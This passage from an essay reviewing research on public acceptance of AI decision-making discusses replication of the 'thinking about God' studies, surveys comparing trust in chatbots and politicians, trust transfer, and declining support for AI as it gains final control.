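Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely replicated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online. Thinking about God had no significant effect on reliance on AI in these replications. The entry in FORRT's replication atlas, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of .03, .02, .03 and .00 for the first four. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not say why their results differed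 from the original ones.

In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) answered that the effect depends on how well participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. Both explanations are plausible, but people who write carefully about God when asked may differ from people who write carefully about something else, so analyzing only the careful writers loses the benefit of random assignment. A new experiment could settle the matter by measuring attitudes to AI beforehand and using a task that nearly everyone completes.

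The data on robo-advisers are correlational, and religious people may differ from others in wealth, age or access to human advisers. Jackson and colleagues found the opposite association: people whose jobs exposed them more to AI were less religious. Both findings can be true, since using AI at work differs from being willing to take its advice, but neither shows that belief in God leads people to accept AI.

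### Distrust of politicians

In September 2025, Albania's government appointed a chatbot named Diella as a minister. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) presented this as a sign that trust is moving from politicians to AI. Citizens who feel they have no influence over politicians might welcome such a change, since they would have little influence to lose.

In international polls, a sizeable minority rate AI above politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues surveys, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. In the fourth round, in 2025, nearly 38% of 1,052 people said something similar about their government representatives, according to *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

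A higher figure from the same project, 58%, needs more care because three publications describe it differently. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. If those are the underlying answers, between 30% and 58% trusted the chatbot but not the officials. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% as the result for the question about better decisions, for which Agnew, the project's research director, gives 37%.

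The comparison is also uneven because a chatbot answers one person's questions and asks for nothing obvious in return, while a politician has to raise taxes and disappoint some voters to satisfy others. People would probably trust a chatbot less if it made unpopular decisions, such as closing their local hospital. Participants also answered through an interface that uses AI, which may have put off people who dislike the technology.

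Most surveys find that people who distrust politicians are less likely to favour AI, so even an accurate total would not show that distrust *causes* support for it. In a survey of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, those who trusted the government more were more open to the use of AI in parliament (The Conversation, 2025). *In AI We Trust* (2025), a national survey of American adults, found that people who trusted the organisations managing AI supported it more, partly because they saw fewer risks and more benefits.

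The same holds for trust in other people. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that Americans who thought most people could be trusted supported further AI development more than those who thought one can't be too careful (1.11 against 0.89 on its scale of agreement). In the same data, Republican support for AI appeared to overtake Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Donald Trump won the election. Voters who had just gained influence seem to have become relatively more favourable to AI, although the parties' positions on AI may also explain this.

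*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes research on "trust transfer", in which people's trust in political leaders and local government carries over to the AI systems those leaders and governments use. A citizen who thinks officials are corrupt has good reason to expect them to use AI corruptly. The polls in which people prefer AI to politicians avoid this problem because they don't specify who would run the system. An experiment could test for trust transfer by describing the same AI system as run by the government, a court or an independent body.

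In the experiment on AI in British government by Wuttke and colleagues, 49.0% of answers favoured less AI and 19.3% favoured more, even though participants had reason to look for an alternative to politicians. Across all five versions, trust in the government averaged 3.01 out of 7 and the sense of lost control averaged 4.96. Three of the versions described a serious problem with AI, so those percentages overstate how much people would object before hearing about any problem.

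Earlier surveys are less one-sided. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that Americans often distrusted the institutions developing and managing AI but did not necessarily oppose its development. The paper also cites a British survey in which a large majority felt unable to influence the development of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2020 global survey in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI making decisions, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. The people with more influence at work were more enthusiastic, as in Ren and Hu's experiments with imagined bosses.

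People in less democratic countries tend to be more accepting of AI, which favours the endorsement argument. This accounts for part of the higher acceptance in emerging economies. Citizens who cannot vote out their government may see less to lose when AI takes over its decisions. But such countries also differ in economic growth, in their media and in how governments present AI, and comparing countries does not show which citizens feel powerless.

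### Rejecting politicians and endorsing AI

A voter who thinks AI would make better decisions than her representative may have a high opinion of AI or a very low opinion of the representative. Pollsters could find out which by asking the same people to compare politicians with judges, a panel of randomly chosen citizens and a coin toss. If a voter prefers all of these to politicians, her answer about AI mainly reflects her low opinion of politicians.

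Experiments give some support to the idea that human failings make AI look better. When people decide who should allocate scarce resources, they tend to prefer humans even though they think AI is more impartial, but this preference reverses after they are reminded of human bias. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found a preference for AI without such a reminder. More than 60% of participants in its online experiment chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute earnings, and concern about bias did not explain the choice. But participants judged the decisions more favourably when a human had made them. People may therefore vote for an AI system in advance and then like its decisions less than they would a human's.

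People who lose faith in democracy do not necessarily gain faith in AI. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes a study based on a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and the researchers linked this view to more negative attitudes toward democracy. Someone who fears for her job may blame politicians for failing to protect it and AI for threatening it. Group-based control theorists would expect her to look for a movement that opposes both.

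### Giving up an appeal

People can approve of AI in a poll without consequence, but a person who gives up her right to appeal has to live with the system's mistakes. No researchers appear to have asked people who feel little control to choose whether to give up that right. The experiments by Schaap and Bosse come closest, since participants could trade the final say for better results. However, those who did so were choosing an adviser for themselves and had no ruling to appeal against.

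Support for AI usually falls as it gets more control over final decisions. In the British and Japanese survey, people were more favourable to AI that helps members of parliament than to AI that decides in their place, and resistance to handing over decisions was especially strong in the UK. In a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, included in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, people considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate.

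The Global Dialogues show the same gap between thinking AI would decide well and wanting it in control. About 37% thought AI could decide better than their representatives, but only 28% agreed in a separate question that AI should set aside existing rules or overrule those in charge when it works out that this would lead to a better result. In the ninth round, people strongly preferred AI that helps them understand issues and make their own choices. That preference fits poorly with the idea that people want AI to take charge, because such help would give them more control.

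*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* asked separately how acceptable it would be for AI to make a decision and how people and AI should ideally share it. Researchers could test the endorsement argument in the invented benefits office with a similar pair of questions. They would measure how much control claimants feel over their lives, ask whether they approve of the AI system, and then offer faster payments to those who agree to give up the right to appeal to a human.

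If a lack of control leads people to endorse AI, the claimants who feel least in control should approve of it more and accept the offer more often. The offer would have to be the same size for everyone, and the analysis would have to adjust for income, because a claimant who is behind on her rent may give up an appeal just to be paid sooner.
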